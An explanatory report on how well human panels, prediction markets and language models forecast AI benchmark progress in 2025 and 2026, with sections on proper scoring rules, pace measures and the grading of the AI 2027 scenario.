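The table compares the median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. Where there are two starting values, the second is the value after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The last column shows the share of 80% intervals that contained the actual score.

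| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% or 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30 to 40 points, depending on the starting values. The respondents as a group therefore anticipated most of a very large rise, unlike the participants in the 2022 tournament.

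The survey's medians did not clearly beat a fitted curve. Pimpale and colleagues had extrapolated 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, both slightly closer to the outcome than the survey's medians. On RE-Bench, the survey's 1.1 was much closer than the curve's 0.73, but that curve started from low-elicitation scores. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast also had no clear advantage over extending the trend.

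Cybench is the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was off by 20 points or more. Individual errors should largely have cancelled out across 345 answers, so most of that gap was an error the forecasters shared. Part of it came from the starting score, which was 10 points below the best result already achieved.

### How one announcement changed the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Of the 413 respondents ranked on AI Futures Project's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The later forecasts were generally higher.

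The difference was greatest on FrontierMath, where o3 had apparently raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% already exceeded the earlier median for the end of 2025. The median forecast was therefore roughly 10% before the announcement and roughly 50% afterwards.

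The outcome was 40.7%, so the overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, although neither group's median was. The overall median was this accurate partly because of when the survey ran. It would have been far too low if the survey had closed before o3, and about 10 points too high if the survey had opened afterwards.

People who followed the benchmark closely also made the second mistake. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was not unreasonable.

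### Did people know how unsure they were?

Across the five benchmarks, respondents gave 684 valid 80% intervals, and 557 of them (81.4%) contained the outcome. That is very close to 80%, so by this measure respondents judged their own uncertainty well.

The coverage figure is uncertain because all 684 intervals depend on only five outcomes, and several of those were correlated, since the same new models raised most of the scores. Faster or slower progress that year could have produced a very different figure. Fewer than 40% of the answers included a valid interval, and the people who gave one may have been more careful than the rest. The coverage for OSWorld may also be based on the score Epoch AI first published, 66.3%, which it later raised to 72.6%.

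Even so, coverage varied less than the accuracy of the medians. The median for Cybench was 20 points too low, but 70% of the intervals still included the outcome. Many people who expected a score of about 60% must therefore have thought a score above 80% was possible.

### Short and long timelines

The survey also asked respondents when they expected machines to be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Their answers make it possible to check whether those who expected such machines soon were better at predicting a year's progress.

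People whose date was 2030 or earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found them about as accurate as everyone else. Their average accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for people with later dates (higher is better). The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). If the two groups were equally accurate in general, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 39% of such comparisons.

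Scores on OSWorld and Cybench rose faster than the median forecast, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly, and scores on the other two benchmarks were close to it. Someone who gave high forecasts for every benchmark would have done better on the first two and worse on SWE-bench Verified.

AI Futures Project notes that the respondents' median date for such machines was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which "naively" suggests the world is on track for 2030. But people who expected the machines much later predicted the same scores just as well, so accuracy over one year doesn't show which group is right about the longer term. Epoch AI points out that people may also disagree about the date because they interpret benchmarks differently, not because they expect different scores.

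The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that, in the 2022 tournament, correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

Some well-known forecasters ranked high in 2025. Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came 14th. Among the staff of AI Futures Project who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. All three did especially well on Cybench. They did worst on questions where they expected too much progress, which were SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. But people chose whether to attach their names, so the list of names may leave out prominent forecasters who did badly.

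### The same people on revenue, risk and public concern

The same respondents did worse on the survey's other questions, which covered what AI would do outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. An outdated starting value of $4.7 billion explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

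Only 57.7% of the 111 valid intervals for revenue contained the outcome, the lowest coverage of any question in the survey. Respondents were overconfident, and they greatly underestimated AI revenue even though, as a group, they expected unusually fast AI progress.

Forecasts of public concern, by contrast, tended to be too high. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, around 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few people forecast more than 5%, some because they expected job losses to alarm the public.

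The last group of questions was about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would, and both did. For help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. The organisers had expected in May to annul that question because OpenAI had since changed its categories, but Epoch AI counts the rise as having happened. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.

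Three yes-or-no outcomes are too few to test whether probabilities of 30%, 60% and 65% were well judged. The revenue forecast is stronger evidence that success in forecasting benchmarks didn't extend to other questions.

### Very small crowds

Forecasting sites copied the survey's questions, but few people answered them. In February 2025, Metaculus had three to five forecasters on each benchmark. Their estimates for the end of that year were 1.01 on RE-Bench, 77.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 52.3% on OSWorld and 14% on FrontierMath.

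The first two estimates were fairly close to the outcomes, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was closer than the survey's. The OSWorld estimate was 20 points too low, and the FrontierMath estimate was 27 points too low. The FrontierMath estimate was also well below the score of about 25% that OpenAI had already reported for o3.

In a group this small, one new answer can change the result substantially. The estimates for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld each moved by 12 points or more in the week before the snapshot. Larger groups were not necessarily more accurate. The median forecast was 94.2% among ten people on SWE-bench Verified and 0.933 among sixteen on RE-Bench. Both were further from the outcomes than the smaller groups' estimates.

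Manifold had a thinly traded market on RE-Bench. In May 2025, its traders gave a 19% chance to the range from 1.0 to 1.2, where the outcome later fell, and 24% to the range just below. The market's median was about 1.1, which matches the survey's. But the odds were spread almost evenly from under 0.8 to over 1.6, so the market indicated little beyond the median.

### A chosen panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025 to collect forecasts from a more carefully composed group. Every month, LEAP surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes the full survey questions and the results for each, so outsiders can later check what the panel predicted.

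The fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked about AI research and development. The median expert expected the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The result looks less dramatic as a count of problems. The set had only 15, so the median expert's forecast amounted to about two solved in 2026 and five by 2030. The forecast was clearly too low, but five problems are too few to measure how far the experts misjudged progress.

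Forecasts also varied widely around the median, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use questions like this one to identify good forecasters and then look at what they expect about other matters. The results on short and long timelines suggest that identifying them will take more than one or two questions.

### What the panel expected of time horizons

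In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest such horizon at the start of the survey as 1.5 hours. These were the medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
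| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey ended, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and about 18 minutes below the experts' median of 3.4 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. A few panellists may have answered in the survey's last three days, when the new measurement was public, so forecasts made without it could have been slightly lower than these medians.

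The medians imply a particular rate of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings. Between the start of the survey and the end of the year there were 8.4 months, so the experts' implied doubling time is

$$D = \frac{8.4}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 7.1 \text{ months}$$

The panel's forecast implies almost exactly the doubling time that METR originally estimated for the years since 2019. By April 2026, METR had put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached nearly six hours by the end of the year.

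The experts' two answers also don't fit a steady exponential trend. They are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.23 doublings, so reaching 8 hours in 2030 would mean at least 29 months per doubling. The superforecasters' answers imply 10 to 20 months. However, these are medians from two separate questions, so they may not describe what any single person believes.

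In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to the AI progress that occurred. In LEAP's fourth survey, experts still tended to predict more progress where the two groups differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did. They had also raised their ratings of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts had. The panel gave these ratings in mid-2025 and again nine months later, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

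The LEAP panel remains much more cautious about the long run than AI Digest's respondents. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, whereas AI Digest's respondents gave a median of 2030 for human-level machines. But the definitions differ, and LEAP's requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

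### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work. One of its software engineering questions is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon in 2026.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* follows the same rules. To settle the question, the organisers take the models that set a record on release within the 12 months before the latest record, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

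$$\ln h(t) = a + bt, \qquad D = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

Because the line uses all the record-setting models of the period, one unusual measurement matters less than it would in a question about the highest horizon. Still, one trader observed that the answer is sensitive to the highest value from late 2025. METR revised the late-2025 values upward in January, which makes the rise during 2026 look slower.

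In a March 2026 copy of the market, traders gave almost equal chances, 17% or 18%, to each of the four fastest ranges, from under 3 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. The median was about 3.9 months. They put only 5% on more than seven months, roughly the rate that LEAP's experts implied a few weeks later. The two groups were forecasting slightly different quantities, since the market uses METR's standard 50% horizon and LEAP asked about the 80% horizon, but they still held very different views on how fast the same models were improving.

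The market odds of a doubling time under three months also rose from about 7% in January to 18% by March. Between those dates, METR published its faster trend and added Claude Opus 4.6. One trader had noted in January that a doubling time that short would require four doublings within the year and a horizon of roughly 80 hours.

One trader calculated from seven models that the rule would have given 3.7 months if METR had stopped measuring after Opus 4.6. The 3.6 months reported for METR's newer suite would fall in the same range, from 3.5 to 4 months. Under the rules, the organisers can switch to that suite only if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty at the same length. METR made the new tasks more open-ended, so Lifland, who resolves the question, may have to judge whether they qualify.

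Cotra came third in 2025, but her 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon missed early, and she withdrew it within two months.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also make the forecasts, which is much cheaper than recruiting several hundred people. They have come close to the best human forecasters on general questions about future events, but the evidence is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi in which several models make forecasts and another weighs their reasoning. The system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

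In a different contest in early 2026, ten professional forecasters still beat the leading bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and that the professionals answered 99 of the same questions.

Scientific progress seems to be harder for the models to forecast. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances from eight disciplines. When the models were asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, each was right about half the time. Always answering "no" would have been right in 57% of cases.

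The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this lateness probably comes from the design of the test, because Wu and colleagues included only advances published by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed for delays would look too late on this sample, since it leaves out any advances delayed past that date.

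The main evidence on benchmark scores in particular comes from *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, by Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025). They collected 2,290 results that two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, achieved on benchmarks described in research papers. For each result, a program described the benchmark and the test conditions, leaving out the benchmark's name and all scores. Another language model used the description to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

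The best predictor, GPT-5, missed by an average of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score in the sample would have missed by 21.4 and 23.0 points. With the descriptions, GPT-5's error was therefore about a third smaller than that of the simple guess, even though the simple guess used the true average. On coding benchmarks, the error was 15.1 points.

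Park and colleagues also gave some of the descriptions to seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning, who made 20 predictions each. The students' predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, only about two points better than guessing the average score, and GPT-5 did better on the same items. Seven people are too few to show that language models predict scores better than experts, but the task is evidently hard for both.

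A model that had seen the papers in training could have remembered the answers. But the error hardly changed for papers published after GPT-5's training data ended, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation. Web search was a bigger problem, because GPT-5's built-in search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. Park and colleagues replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers, and the error fell only slightly, to 14.0 points.

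GPT-5 was better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at predicting exact scores. When Park and colleagues compared two parts of the same benchmark under identical test conditions, GPT-5 usually identified the one with the higher score, especially if the gap was large. Someone designing a new benchmark could use these rankings to rule out tasks that are too easy before paying people to build them.

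In about a third of the 100 largest forecasting errors on benchmarks scored by accuracy, GPT-5 stayed too close to the score that random guessing would give. In another third, it underestimated how small errors add up over several steps. The second mistake would matter for research and engineering benchmarks, because an agent that fixes a bug or tunes a training script has to get many steps right in a row.

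GPT-5's average error of 15 points is larger than the 10 points by which the AI Digest survey's medians missed, but the two tasks were different. The survey's respondents knew the benchmark and its current best score, so they had a starting value and a trend to work from when predicting how much better the following year's models would be. GPT-5 predicted an existing model's score on a benchmark it could not identify. Its 15-point error therefore does not show how far language models would miss on a year-ahead forecast.

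In one test, Park and colleagues had GPT-5 predict 79 scores from papers so new that search engines had not yet indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points without web search and 14.1 with it. For the 23 predictions it rated as more than 50% likely to be accurate, the average error was 9.3 points.

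## Scoring a forecast and measuring the pace of progress against it

The simplest score for a numerical forecast is the distance between its median and the outcome. On Cybench, the AI Digest survey's median was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so the error was 20 percentage points. This score doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was. If two forecasters both gave a median of 62%, one with an 80% interval of 60% to 64% and the other with an 80% interval of 40% to 85%, they would have the same error, even though only the first considered 82% very unlikely.

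### Scoring a whole distribution

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the frontier score on some benchmark will pass 80% this year, and reports a probability *r*. The outcome counts as 1 if the score passes 80% and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is simply the distance between *r* and the outcome, the expected penalty is

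$$0.7(1-r) + 0.3r = 0.7 - 0.4r$$

An honest report of 70% costs 0.42 on average, but a report of 100% costs only 0.30. This rule rewards exaggeration, so it isn't proper. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, squares the distances:

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2$$

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Whatever probability the forecaster believes, reporting it gives the lowest expected squared error.

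A benchmark score can take many values, so a forecast of it is a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[y \le x]\big)^2\,dx$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome of *x* or less, *y* is the actual outcome, and the last term is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The penalty is in the benchmark's units. If the forecaster names a single number with complete certainty, the penalty equals the absolute difference between that number and the outcome.

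If forecasters give only an 80% interval, a proper penalty is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. With an outcome of 82% on Cybench, an interval from 52% to 72% receives a penalty of 20 + 10 × 10, or 120 points, and an interval from 40% to 85% receives 45. If the outcome had been 65%, the penalties would have been 20 for the narrow interval and 45 for the wide one.

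A forecast given as a distribution also shows how surprising an outcome is, which a median alone does not. In August 2026 Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much AI would be speeding up AI progress by November. The model gave less than a 4% chance to a factor of 1.7 or more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty here is more than 3.2, compared with 0.7 for an event given an even chance. But the outcome is itself an estimate. METR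 would not be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and near the low end of that range the model's forecast would look much better.

### Comparing a forecast with two baselines

An error of ten points is small if the score rose by 40 points and large if it rose by five. Graders therefore compare a forecast with one that needs no insight, such as the assumption that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue. The comparison gives a skill score:

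$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as good as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse forecast has a negative skill.

The survey's median forecast had a skill of 0.94 on RE-Bench against the no-change baseline. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, its skill based on average error was 0.67 with the starting values updated for o3, or 0.75 with the original ones. The choice of starting value matters far more for SWE-bench Verified alone, where the skill is 0.73 from a start of 55% but only 0.23 from 71.7%, because the score rose just nine points from the higher start and the median missed by seven.

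When scores rise quickly, almost any forecast of a rise beats a forecast of no change, so the past trend is usually the harder baseline to beat. But the same history can be extrapolated in several ways. Epoch AI noticed that respondents who relied on past growth to forecast RE-Bench seemed to reach different forecasts because they extrapolated differently. A fair comparison therefore needs a trend fixed before the outcome was known, such as the curves Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025. Against those curves, the survey's median forecast had a skill of −0.16 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.25 on Cybench.

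Extrapolating a trend is a weak baseline when growth speeds up. For the revenue question, Epoch AI estimated that the three companies' true annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and found that many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the true figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome of $30.4 billion. Todd (2026) describes a similar error in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In March 2025 he published projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and by October 2026 he judged them too slow.

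### Points, log-odds or months

Dividing the gain that happened by the gain that the forecaster predicted gives a rough measure of pace. A ratio of 1 means that progress matched the forecast, and 2 means that the score rose twice as much as predicted. These are the ratios for the 2025 survey, in percentage points (or units of normalised score for RE-Bench) and in log-odds:

| Benchmark | Start | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds |
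|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.06 | none |
| Cybench | 35% | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 0.78 | 0.69 |

RE-Bench scores can't be converted to log-odds because they can exceed 1. On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, using log-odds moves the ratios further from 1, because points near the top of the scale count for more. The error on Cybench was nearly three times the error on SWE-bench Verified when measured in points, but less than twice as large in log-odds.

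A wrong starting value can distort the ratio more than the choice of scale does. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% on Cybench, and starting from that value raises the ratio in percentage points to 2.18. The higher ratio makes the forecasts look less accurate, but the forecasters would probably have predicted more than 62% if the organisers had given them the correct starting value.

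Percentage points are the natural unit if the question asked for them, and in the middle of the scale they behave much like log-odds. Log-odds are better for comparing growth at different score levels. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The two gains are almost equal in points, but in log-odds the gain was larger on the longer tasks (1.28 against 1.05), where the success rate nearly tripled.

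Log-odds exaggerate small gains near zero, and near the top the result depends on the assumed maximum score. If the highest attainable score on SWE-bench Verified is 90% rather than 100%, the ratio of actual to forecast gain from a start of 71.7% falls from 0.48 to 0.34, because the forecast of 88% is then close to the maximum.

Calendar time avoids both problems. The grader looks up when the frontier score reached the predicted level and compares that date with the forecast. The result is the same in points and log-odds, because a score passes 62% on the same day in either unit. The ratios in the table can be read as estimates of this pace. If Cybench scores rose evenly in log-odds through 2025, they passed 62% after 6.2 months instead of the predicted 12, which is 1.93 times the forecast pace. If they rose evenly in points, they took 6.9 months, which gives 1.74. A grader who has the actual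 release dates doesn't need either assumption.

Months are also the most useful unit for a company that has to prepare safeguards. Todd uses months to judge predictions by the leaders of AI companies, which he found only slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But frontier scores jump when a company releases a model, so one release can shift the date they reach the predicted level by weeks or months. If they haven't reached that level yet, the grader knows only that the delay is at least the time since the predicted date.

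### Why five benchmarks are not five tests

The same few models set most of the records in 2025. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five depend on the same underlying ability. If a company finds a better way to train models, all the scores are likely to rise together, and a forecaster who didn't expect the improvement will be wrong about several benchmarks at once.

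Suppose a forecaster gives well-calibrated 80% intervals for five questions each year. If the questions are independent, the chance that all five intervals miss is about one in 3,000. If one common cause decides all five outcomes, all five intervals are right in four years out of five and all five miss in the other year. Either result would then be only weak evidence for or against the forecaster.

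Real benchmarks lie between these cases. If every pair of forecast errors has a correlation ρ, then *n* questions tell us as much about the average error as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five questions are equivalent to 1.7 independent tests if the correlation between them is 0.5, and to 1.2 if it is 0.8. One year of results can't establish the correlation. The 2025 median forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so causes specific to each benchmark also mattered.

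With the updated starting values, the five ratios in points average 1.15. Even if the questions were independent, the standard error would be 0.19, which is too large to tell whether progress was faster than the respondents expected. But the year's results are strong evidence against any forecast that scores would stall, since all five rose substantially.

Todd finds that over 18 months superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is weak evidence about who is good at forecasting, because sorting the groups by how much progress they expect would give roughly the same order. When progress is fast, the most optimistic groups will tend to score well whether or not they understand the subject better. Separating optimism from understanding would take a year of slow progress, or questions on which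 the groups rank differently by optimism.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

*AI 2027* is a scenario that lays out a path over several years, so actual progress can be compared with it. AI Futures Project describes the method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, estimating how fast reality is moving along it, and then shifting the remaining forecast to match. The estimate is a pace multiplier, where 1 means reality is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

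If progress runs at a constant multiple *m* of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario places *T* months after its starting date should come after *T*/*m* months. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its rapid phase fills 2027, which is 21 to 33 months later. At a pace of 0.65, that phase would instead run from month 32 to month 51, or from December 2027 to mid-2029. Those dates match the group's own unadjusted dates.

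The scenario's clearest benchmark prediction was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. Progress from the scenario's starting score of 72% was therefore only 0.19 times as fast as predicted. It would have been 0.54 times as fast if measured from Binksmith and colleagues' lower starting score of 62%.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was much more favorable. It put progress about one month behind the scenario and judged that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Taking six months to cover the scenario's first five would be a pace of about 0.83. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still 80.9% at the end of December, so at least the prediction for that benchmark had not come true. The review's judgment fits the scenario's descriptions of AI agents better than it fits the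 predicted benchmark score.

### How the weights change the grade

In February 2026 the authors graded 15 numerical predictions. When they averaged by category, they found that progress was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, and they settled on roughly 65%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. At the lowest of these rates, events that the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in April 2028, and at the highest they would happen in May 2027.

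Much of the difference comes from computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. AI Futures Project says compute growth was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average 53% to give an overall mean of 75%. The authors prefer categories because they are less unsure about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is reasonable for forecasting when AI will reach a given ability, but someone grading the authors' general skill as forecasters would have less reason to discount predictions they got right.

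When categories are weighted equally, a single odd result can strongly affect the overall grade. The grade for uplift in AI research was 17%. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the scenario and that the overall grade of 65% mostly reflected other things, such as benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that uplift had grown at a rate similar to what the authors expected, but that they had overestimated its starting level.

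Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a scenario has uplift rising from 1.30 to 1.60 over some period, and later evidence suggests that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The growth is the same, but a grader who measures from the scenario's starting value counts a gain of 0.05 out of a predicted 0.30, a pace of 17%. (Lifland's comment on the same page describes progress as 17% slower than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%, but Kokotajlo's explanation fits the lower figure.) If the old starting value was wrong, the world really is behind the scenario, but that does not mean uplift will keep growing at a sixth of the predicted rate, which the pace method assumes when it stretches the remaining dates.

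Another category combined companies' revenue and valuation into a grade of 80%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but valuation alone was at 44% of the predicted pace. A few months later, Lifland wrote on Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend. Private companies' valuations change mainly when the companies raise money, so a valuation grade depends heavily on whether it is assigned just before or just after a funding round.

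### Two curves for the same scenario

The authors compared growth in METR's 80% time horizon with two versions of their own prediction. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. They chose this trajectory from the model's simulations in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, as in the scenario. The graph they had originally shared showed a steeper curve because of an error, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

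Which figure to use depends on what the grade is for. The corrected trajectory is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, because readers in 2025 saw the graph. In an average over five categories, for example, replacing 0.66 with 1.04 in one of them would raise the overall grade by almost eight percentage points.

Correcting the graph doesn't settle the matter either, because very different curves fit the same scenario. On the central trajectory, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. On a hand-drawn trajectory in the authors' newer model, also at the speed of *AI 2027*, it reaches about a year, which is roughly four doublings more. Naam would also compare the curve with real work instead of METR's tasks. He reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than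 the scenario predicts, so this change would lower the forecast's grade.

### Later gradings

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August and found that actual progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75% as a single figure.

Some of the rise from 65% came from new grading rules. AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also began grading uplift separately for the public and for AI companies' internal use. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it removes one of the scenario's worst misses from the average. A grader would have to apply the August rules to the February data to find out how much of the rise came from progress itself.

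The largest numerical error in August was in the forecast for public attention to AI, where the authors' chosen survey measure had hardly moved. A pace multiplier also leaves out events that didn't happen. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

They gave the grading little weight in their own forecasts. A pace of 75% implies that an "automated coder" (an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of the grading, to November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

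In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, uplift, a closely related measure, had been far behind it. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared growth in a capability index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. With public models alone, the data would also fit a single jump in early 2026 followed by growth at the old rate. Including Anthropic's internal models strengthens the case for a lasting speedup, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings METR relied on.

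Progress can be faster than the scenario's current pace while the pace multiplier is still below 100%, because the multiplier averages over the whole period since April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, 16 months of real time cover 12 months of the scenario. If progress then ran at one and a half times the scenario's pace for three months, it would have covered 16.5 scenario months in 19 real ones, a multiplier of 87%. Anyone who used that average to predict the next few months would expect progress at little more than half its current speed.

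## Finding out why a forecast missed

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 20 points too low on Cybench and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Either miss is easy to explain afterwards, but a good explanation has to account for both the direction and the size of the miss. For example, faulty tasks usually hold scores down, so they can't explain why Cybench scores rose faster than expected.

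A sensible search starts with checks that need only arithmetic and leaves those that need new test runs until later:

1. Correct the starting value and repeat the forecast with the same expected growth.
2. Compare the remaining error with the score's margin of error, and look up when the score reached the forecast level. If it did so soon after the deadline, the timing of one release may explain the miss.
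3. Look at other benchmarks. If most of them missed in the same direction, the cause probably affects models in general. If only one did, it is probably specific to that benchmark.
4. Run an old model in the new set-up and a new model in the old one, to separate better models from better testing.
5. Read the tasks that every strong model fails, which may be faulty, and the tasks that a model solves without the information it needed, which may have been in its training data.
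6. Test the same models on fresh tasks of the same kind.
7. Read the reasons that forecasters gave at the time.

The first step is simplest in log-odds, written here as ℓ:

$$\ell(y) - \ell(\hat y) = \big[\ell(s) - \ell(\hat s)\big] + \big[g - \hat g\big]$$

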